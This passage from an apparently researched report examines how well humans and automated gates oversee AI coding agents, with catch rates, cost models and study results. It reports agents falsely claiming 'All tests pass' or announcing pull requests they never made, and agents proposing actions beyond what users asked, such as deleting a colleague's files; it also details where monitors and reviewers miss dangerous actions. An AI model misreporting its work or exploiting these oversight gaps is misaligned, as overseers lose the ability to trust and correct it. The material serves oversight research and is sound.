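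Players had much more trouble when the danger wasn't in the command itself. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project's files list under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script just above the prompt. A user with an allow-rule for `npm run` commands wouldn't have seen a prompt at all. Players also blocked many safe commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine task for programmers.

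*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

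Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
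| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Part of the improvement came from greater suspicion. By the d′ formula, people with the short description would have caught about 57% of unsafe requests if they had only become suspicious enough to reject 14% of safe ones. The remaining gain, from 57% to 76%, reflects a better ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Only 20 people used each kind of prompt, and the last improvement, from the log to the statement of consequences, could be due to chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, which a user facing hundreds of them may not accept.

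The third experiment in the table provides a small test of whether people take more care when they see fewer prompts. One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 of an agent's actions. For another group of 44, a model first allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The second group blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the first group. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts helped. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone.

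The model in that experiment flagged every unwanted action, but people then let nearly half of them through. A gate that refers flagged actions to a person stops only the ones that person rejects, whereas Anthropic's comparison counted commands that the gate blocked by itself.

People also disagreed with the researcher about what counted as an error. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Excluding that action, they caught 68% of the errors. Some of the "missed" errors in such studies are actions that people don't mind.

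### What users approve in ordinary work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier report, so the share they refuse has fallen by more than half. Approval rates don't measure what share of errors users catch. Users may have become less careful, or agents may have proposed fewer bad commands. Cautious users may also have switched to the gate, so a larger share of those still answering prompts may approve them out of habit.

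Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands, which is plausible because a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted. But according to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and then saying what to change. Much of the 39% may therefore be users asking for ordinary revisions, such as a simpler design, rather than catching errors.

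*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with code doesn't seem to carry over to approval prompts. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

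*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 practitioners said they handled permission requests: 48% read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People who volunteer for surveys may not be typical, and they probably overstate how careful they are. Still, most said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so approving routine requests quickly doesn't prove that they approve everything quickly.

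OpenAI's figures for a similar approval step don't supply the missing data on human reviewers. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to go beyond Codex's restricted area in a sample of internal work from March 2026. The company compared the reviewer's answers with requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable way to measure how often the reviewer would interrupt people, but it can't show whether the reviewer or the users are better at catching errors, because it treats the users' approvals as correct.

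### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions that used the gate, compared with the 6.3% of flagged manual sessions mentioned in the first section. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, on which deleting rows from a production database scores 7.

These figures come from real work, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so people who used the gate may have been more skilled or had safer tasks. The percentages also depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 2,600 of 100,000 automated ones, then at the published rates about 63 manual sessions and 62 automated ones would contain serious harm.

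Some of the harm in manual sessions could also have come from commands that no one was asked to approve, because so many broad allow-rules were in use. The comparison is therefore between two ways of running the agent, including the rules people set up to avoid prompts. This helps in choosing a default, but it doesn't measure how well people review the prompts they see.

### What the gate misses

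The gate performs worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic tested the earlier version on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the gate identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

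Such errors depend on what the user meant, and the gate often has no way to determine that. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the gates in three coding agents on tasks with vague requests. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. Only the user's own files should be deleted, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files and the gate approves.

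| Gate | Catch rate, limits unstated | False rejection rate, limits unstated | Catch rate, limits stated | False rejection rate, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% | 74% to 80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% | 80% | 2% |

When the request left the limits unstated, none of the gates rejected forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. By the definition in the first section, they were close to merely certifying the agent's work. That judgment is partly unfair, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Adding one sentence that stated the limits sharply raised the catch rates and reduced false rejections. With that sentence added, the agents also proposed no forbidden actions in 384 further runs.

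Human review might add more here than in Anthropic's experiment, because the user knows whose files they meant. But that would only help if the prompt showed who owns the files and the user read it. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so we don't know how many errors people would have caught.

According to Anthropic, the gate is now the default first check for terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user can then approve actions the gate blocked by mistake, but also actions it was right to block.

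Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This advice is consistent with the experiment, even though the testers added so little to the gate, because they had no reason to think that any particular prompt mattered. Someone who sets aside time to check one change to a live database is looking for problems and can find out what the command would affect. They may do much better than 13.6%, though no experiment has yet measured how much better. They also have to make sure that the program prompts them, for instance by adding a rule that forces a prompt before every deployment even when the gate is on.

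## Checking an agent's finished work

A person can review an agent's work after it finishes instead of approving each command. The reviewer can then choose when to look and judge related changes together, which is why *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewing work in batches. In the earlier auditor example, a reviewer who saw the whole job could spot the raw invoices.

Checking an agent's finished work only works if the reviewer can still undo the result, as with unmerged code. The reviewer also has to work out what the agent did. In the main laboratory study of this kind of review, programmers fixed 39% of the errors that the supplied tests didn't reveal.

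### Reconstructing what the agent did

A coding agent usually ends a session with a summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these summaries with the logs of thousands of real sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. On average, the claims covered about one action in eleven. Any readable summary has to leave out most actions, so this alone doesn't show that the summaries mislead anyone.

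Some of the claims were misleading, though. One message ended with "All tests pass", but the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another announced a pull request that the agent hadn't created. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. The unsupported share of all claims is probably lower, because this sample left out claims that simple text matching could settle.

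The agents' final messages described the work least reliably when the agents had changed course. Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further they departed from the plan, the more the final message resembled the plan instead of the work. A reviewer who compared the message with the plan could therefore be wrongly reassured that they matched.

The full log is a better source, if someone reads it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A careful human reader might have done better than the agents, but the AI model that annotated the logs was analysing runs already known to have failed,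 an advantage a reviewer doesn't have. Wang and colleagues also excluded logs of more than 200,000 characters because nobody reads that much in one pass.

### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment in which 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that added up a gym member's charges. In each of two rounds, the agent wrote one correct function, one that visibly failed the supplied tests, and one with a silent defect, an error that passes the supplied tests and can be found only by examining the work.

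Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Each function had to pass the supplied tests before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that those tests covered only basic functionality.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, and recognised another four but failed to fix them.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 | Average minutes |
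|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Drops members from any further classes they attend | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 7.3 |
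| Conflicts | Merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 8.7 |

With about a dozen people per task, each rate is rough, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 75% and 8%. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

Rarity can't explain these misses, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, a far higher rate than in most of the work discussed so far. Half of those defects were silent. If the low-prevalence effect applies to code, reviewers would miss an even larger share of errors when errors are rare. However, the participants had little reason to care about the result. One said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more on a serious one.

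People do much better when they can see that the work has failed a test. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) gave 917 students in an introductory programming course AI-written code that nearly always contained a bug. The students saw which test had failed and could change the code or their instructions to the AI. They succeeded in about 90% of their 2,636 sessions. They had a week, could keep trying, and knew to expect mistakes, so their success rate isn't directly comparable with the 39%. But they never had to decide whether the code needed a closer look, because they already knew it had failed a test.

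### Where the reviews broke down

Participants in the silent-defect experiment rarely relied on the supplied tests alone. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some further checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in the 43 cases where the defect survived:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied tests | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
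| A check of a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| A check that revealed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of these cases, the participant never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. Across all 71 cases, participants produced it through a targeted check 35 times (about half) and recognised what it meant in 30 of those (86%). In terms of the earlier formula, looking in the right place was harder than recognising the defect.

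The billing task shows how specific a check has to be. The code handled ordinary charges and cancellations correctly, so tests of those would pass. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example, or running a test the agent chose, might not expose it.

When the logic is hard to follow, the main obstacle is recognizing errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 programmers, about two thirds of them professionals, judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a function returns a wrong result. About half of the assertions were wrong. Each appeared next to the function it was supposed to check, so there was little to search through.

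The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. This gives a d′ of only 0.6, less than half that of the radiologists in the Boston clinic. If half of the assertions were wrong before review, 41% of the approved ones would still be wrong, so this review came fairly close to merely certifying the work.

Some assertions were much easier to judge than others. In a follow-up, ten other programmers explained their thinking aloud. For the easier assertions, they could usually compare each condition with the written description of the function. Judgements in which intuition played a part were less accurate, with 7 out of 12 wrong.

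### Confidence after a miss

When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that their code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their confidence averaged 4.12 when wrong and 4.30 when right in the first round, and 3.94 and 4.22 in the second. Participants saw how their first three functions had done between the rounds, but this didn't significantly lower their confidence on later silent-defect tasks.

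The programmers who judged assertions were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A team would therefore learn little about which approvals to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they were.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked may be more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The sixteen people who fixed only one of their two silent defects rated themselves nearly a point higher on the one they fixed. But participants gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a bug may itself make someone feel thorough.

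### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

One person interviewed before the experiment recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The experiment offers some weak evidence that this alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

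The first group had only 12 people and the second only six. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 20. Two more successes in the second group would have raised its rate from 9% to 27% and made the difference unremarkable. Only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier in the round or later. So if visible failures helped at all, the benefit was too brief to raise the average. A short-lived effect would fit the visual-search experiments with bursts of common targets.

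The difference between the two rounds was larger, with participants fixing 28% of silent defects in the first and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what to look for, or they may just have had more practice. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", which is useful in an experiment, but that suspicion may fade after a month of good work from an agent.

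### Clearer displays

One remedy for reviewers who struggle to reconstruct an agent's work is to present that work better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

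In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with the standard display. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none reached the right answer.

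The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. People judged whether the agent's answer was right, and for some tasks "not enough information to tell" also counted as a correct reply.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
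| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests another reason why the flowchart did badly. It draws attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when the agent makes a mistake in carrying it out.

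In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

That small gain came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They also rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one.

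When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, though with so few people this could be chance. People were also more confident with the new display, especially when they were wrong. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if it hadn't.

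Kaufman and Murali saw something similar with written explanations. On average, even accurate explanations didn't help programmers judge assertions. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers' accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without an explanation. That drop could be due to chance, but the programmers' confidence showed a small, statistically significant rise.

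AI explanations can also create extra work. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI help with understanding code increased people's mental workload regardless of experience, because they had to check the AI's explanation as well as read the code. By contrast, in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), people who got tests along with AI-written code reported less mental load. Tests give reviewers something concrete to reason about, but lower mental load doesn't show that they caught more errors.

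### What developers do in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, agreed on a plan with the agent and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. This may prevent errors and make the remaining ones easier to find, but interviews can't measure either effect.

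The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Some who did step in found that correcting it halfway didn't get it back on track. One said they had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again. After a review, the agent might change other code while fixing a mistake, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

Many reviewers used shortcuts to save time. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, which is risky if agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps. Others skimmed the code and summaries for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer, who had shipped code in a language they hadn't known a month earlier, said that every line "looked legit" when they reviewed it.

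Many also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Every silent defect in the laboratory experiment would have got past that shortcut. One developer suggested that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. They would then have less to review, but the assertion experiment shows that people can also misjudge AI-written tests.

One developer gave two agents the same instructions and felt more confident when they agreed, but two agents can miss the same errors, just as two people can.

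The developers used these shortcuts more for some work than for other work. One approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dividing limited attention this way is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, when participants mostly gave agents small tasks. The study describes habits worth testing, but it can't show how common they are or how many errors they let through.

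### What went with a successful check

Participants in the silent-defect experiment chose their own ways of checking, so differences between successful and failed reviews are only correlations. The largest difference was whether they checked a risk specific to the task. They fixed 26 of 40 defects (65%) when they did and 2 of 31 (6%) when they didn't.

Part of this gap is almost inevitable, since a check that never tests the faulty requirement can't reveal the defect. People who understood the task well may also have been better at both choosing tests and reading code. But in the earlier experiment with logged passwords, developers randomly assigned to look for security flaws caught far more of them than the others did. So pointing reviewers of agent code to particular requirements would probably help, at least when someone knows which requirements matter.

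Successful reviews also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. Repairing the defect must account for some of the extra time, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers who judged assertions had nothing to repair and also took longer when they caught an error (123 seconds compared with 97).

Making everyone spend longer might still achieve little. Participants spent the least time on the billing task and did best on it. They spent nearly nine minutes on the back-to-back classes task, but only one in twelve fixed the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that people spent a smaller share of their time typing when they fixed a defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

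Skill seemed to matter too. Python beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. In the assertion experiment, neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference in the silent-defect experiment, so people who often delegate work to agents don't necessarily learn to check it well.

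## What the measured rates predict for approval at scale

If people review N actions, the number of harmful ones that get past them is

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c)

where p is the base rate and c is the catch rate. Changing N or p usually changes c as well, because volume, rarity and trust in the agent all tend to lower the catch rate. A company that doubles the number of actions its staff must approve should therefore expect escaped errors to more than double, unless it also adds reviewers.

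### One hundred harmful actions in 100,000

Suppose a company's agents ask to take 100,000 actions in a month, and assume that 100 of them (0.1%) would do harm. At ten seconds each, reviewing them all takes 278 hours. Ten seconds is about right for quick approvals, since people who judged every action in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* took an average of eight.

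| Catch rate | Who achieved it | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that escape | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5 | 95 | 278 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | 14 | 86 | 278 |
| 79% | Hospital pharmacists checking doses | 79 | 21 | 278 |
| 89% | Anthropic's automated gate | 89 | 11 | 0 |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewers spend about 20 hours for each harmful action they stop. If an hour costs $100, review pays for itself only when the average harmful action would have caused more than about $2,000 in damage. At a catch rate of 79%, the threshold is about $350.

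Reviewers working at this pace probably can't match the pharmacists' rate. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues came close, at 76%, but half of the requests were unsafe and the median decision took 33 seconds. At that speed, reviewing 100,000 actions would take about 920 hours.

### Better agents and less careful reviewers

A better agent can make up for a worse reviewer. For a fixed number of actions, fewer errors escape review as long as the miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the base rate of errors shrinks. The Boston mammography figures easily meet this condition, because the miss rate grew 2.5-fold while the share of cancers fell about 50-fold.

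Little is also lost when a poor reviewer stops checking. If the reviewer was catching 13.6% of errors, a 13.6% fall in the agent's error rate makes up for the lost checks. If the reviewer was catching 79%, the error rate would have to fall by 79%.

The baggage-screening game is less reassuring. Players missed the rarest targets at nine times the rate they missed common ones, even though the rarest may have been only seven times as rare. The difference in rarity was probably larger than that, so the game isn't a clear exception, but it suggests that the mammography result may not hold when errors are much rarer than 1%.

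Growth in N can cancel the gain even when the condition holds. Suppose the agent's base rate falls tenfold, to 0.01%, and the miss rate rises as the Boston figures imply, about 1.7-fold for each tenfold fall in the base rate. A reviewer who used to miss 21% of harmful actions now misses 36%. Among 100,000 actions, about four harmful ones get through review instead of 21. If the company then runs ten times as many actions because the agent has improved, 36 get through, compared with 21 before the improvement. The break-even point is a 5.8-fold increase in actions.

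That calculation also assumes that the company hires ten times as many reviewers. With the same staff, each action would get one second.

Increases of this size are plausible. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) cite a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. Lines added rose 281% in the first month, though the gain faded after two months. The volume is far larger inside AI companies. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026.

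### Where to spend the reviewers' hours

The company could show people only a random 1% of actions, or only the 1% that an automated gate flags. If the gate catches 89% of harmful actions, its 1,000 flags include 89 harmful actions and 911 sound ones.

| Design | Actions people see | Share of those that are harmful | Harmful actions that escape | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything and catch 13.6% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 86 | 278 |
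| People review a random 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 99 or more | 3 |
| The gate blocks whatever it flags | 0 | – | 11 | 0 |
| People decide on the flags and catch 54% | 1,000 | 8.9% | 52 | 3 |
| The gate blocks its flags, and people review the rest and catch 5% | 99,000 | 0.011% | 10 | 275 |

Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 actions stops almost no harmful ones, because even perfect reviewers would find only one on average. It is also a poor way to measure the base rate, since the sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful actions.

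Flagging raises the base rate that reviewers face from one in 1,000 to about one in 11, which should make them miss less. It also saves so much time that they could spend almost 17 minutes on each flag within the original 278 hours.

But a person who can overrule the gate can only lower the total catch rate, because any harmful action they release would otherwise have stayed blocked. The total becomes the gate's catch rate multiplied by the person's. The 54% in the table comes from the earlier experiment in which a model had already flagged all seven unwanted actions. Anthropic's test suggests an even lower total. The gate and the tester both objected to only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, so requiring both to object would have stopped 13%. That figure is probably too low, because the testers didn't know that the gate had objected.

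Letting people overrule flags can help because most flags are wrong. In the seven-action experiment, the model also flagged three of the 11 actions that the user's task required. Blocking every flagged action would have let 73% of the required actions go ahead, compared with 97% when people decided. At these rates, people in the example would release about 20 sound actions for every harmful one they let through. Overruling is therefore worthwhile if a harmful action does less than about 20 times as much damage as a needless block.

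A needless block may do little harm if the agent can find another way to do the job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 720 required access outside the agent's restricted area and went to the automated reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 approval requests.

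Having a person review the actions the gate allowed can only raise the total catch rate, but reviewing all of them is close to hopeless because only one in 9,000 is harmful. If reviewers caught 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did with the gate's misses, they would work about 480 hours for each one they stopped. It makes more sense to review only the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose 500 of the allowed actions change live systems, including five of the 11 harmful ones. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 500 and caught 60% of the harmful ones would stop three, at about 28 hours each.

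Users can also set rules in advance. A third group in the seven-action experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the program asked them about. This approach blocked 40% of unwanted actions, compared with 60% when people judged every action. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, these users got fewer prompts and were no stricter about the ones they saw.

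At the largest scale, people can't read even all the work that automated monitoring flags. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring system, which examines agents' work after the fact, flags about 100,000 session records a week. People read about 50 of them, chosen by further automated filtering. Reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

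### When more review catches less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan's model scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent every action, compared with 42% when it was sent only the riskiest 64%. The safest share to send was between 64% and 72% for the three capacities he tried.

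These percentages are weak evidence about real workplaces. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and didn't measure it in people, and he acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. His set of actions was also unusual, because two thirds needed approval or blocking. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, the best share to send for review would presumably be much smaller.

The argument itself holds up better. In the example, people see 89 of the 100 harmful actions if they review only the flags, and all 100 if they review everything. If people make the final decision either way, reviewing everything stops more harmful actions only when the extra 99,000 reviews lower the catch rate by less than 11% of its value. Among Anthropic's testers, the catch rate fell by about 70% over long sessions. Even if tiredness caused only part of that, a fall of 11% would be enough to cancel the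 advantage of reviewing everything.

### Disagreement over what counts as risky

The model treats each action as either harmful or sound, but people often disagree about which it is. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because a language model played all three reviewers, the result shows at most how much instructions about risk can change the labels.

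People do about the same. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should go ahead, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse in 156 situations. All three gave the same answer in 79 of them. On the simpler question of whether the agent should go ahead at all, their agreement was 0.54 on a similar scale.

The students often tolerated actions that nobody had asked for. In one pair of situations, the agent proposes the same calendar change after the user asks either for that change or only for a list of conflicts. Across 12 such pairs, 81% of votes were for going ahead when the user had asked for the action, compared with 53% when they hadn't. The ten AI models that Pochampally tested were much stricter about unrequested actions, and their approval rates fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. An automated gate may therefore block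 actions that its users would have allowed.

When real harm is rare, a small disagreement about what counts as an error can greatly lower the measured catch rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are clearly harmful and reviewers catch 79 of them, but an auditor also counts 1% of the other actions as errors because the user hadn't explicitly asked for them. If the reviewers consider these acceptable and reject only 2% of them, their measured catch rate falls from 79% to 9%. A company should therefore measure clear harms separately from disputed ones.

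### AI reviewers of code

Companies can also use AI to review finished code. Shen and colleagues tested this with 90 changes that agents had written to fix problems in Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models of different sizes reviewed each change at three effort settings.

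Across the nine combinations, the AI reviewers caught between 22% and 55% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. The largest model at high effort did best, catching 55% and rejecting 6%. Its d′ was about 1.7, similar to that of the radiologists in the Boston study, and the review cost about 12 cents. Review at these rates does more than certify the work. If one change in six is wrong before review, about one in 11 of the approved changes is still wrong.

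Adding a second AI reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' errors were independent. The largest model at medium effort caught 29 of the wrong changes and the smallest at high effort caught 27, but 22 of these were the same. Together they caught 34, or 62%, compared with the 76% expected from independent reviewers. By the nuclear-plant handbook's equation, their degree of dependence is about 61%, almost the same as between Anthropic's testers and its gate. Whether a wrong change was caught depended much more on the change than on the model reviewing it.

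In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the reviewer noticed the defect that the stricter tests check for and described it in the written feedback. A person who read that feedback could have caught some of these errors without having to find them.

The AI reviewers may have been right to let some of the defects pass. Shen and colleagues used an AI model to examine the labels. It judged that the original problem report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong changes, and didn't require it for 32. The largest model at high effort caught five of those six. The true catch rate for errors that matter could be well above 55%, but six cases are far too few to estimate how far above. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds a tool that uses AI review, so the company had little to gain from a low catch rate.

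### Measuring a live approval process

A company can measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by planting some. The program occasionally replaces a permission prompt with one for a clearly harmful command, which never runs whatever the user clicks. It records the answer, tells the user that this was a test, and then shows the real prompt. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, using threat image projection.

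The number of seeds needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% margin of error of e,

number of seeds = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / e²

A margin of five percentage points requires about 180 seeds if the catch rate is 13.6%, 255 if it is 79%, and 385 if it is 50%, the worst case. A company that doesn't know its catch rate should plan for 385.

It should also spread the seeds over many people, because some users may be much more careful than others. If ten users get 39 seeds each, and answers from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 390 answers give about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 11 points.

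Scoring individual reviewers takes more seeds. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. The researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the formula they tested, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 threats and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. If seeds were as frequent as at that airport (2.9%), a programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would need about seven weeks to see 100 seeds and more than six months to see 390.

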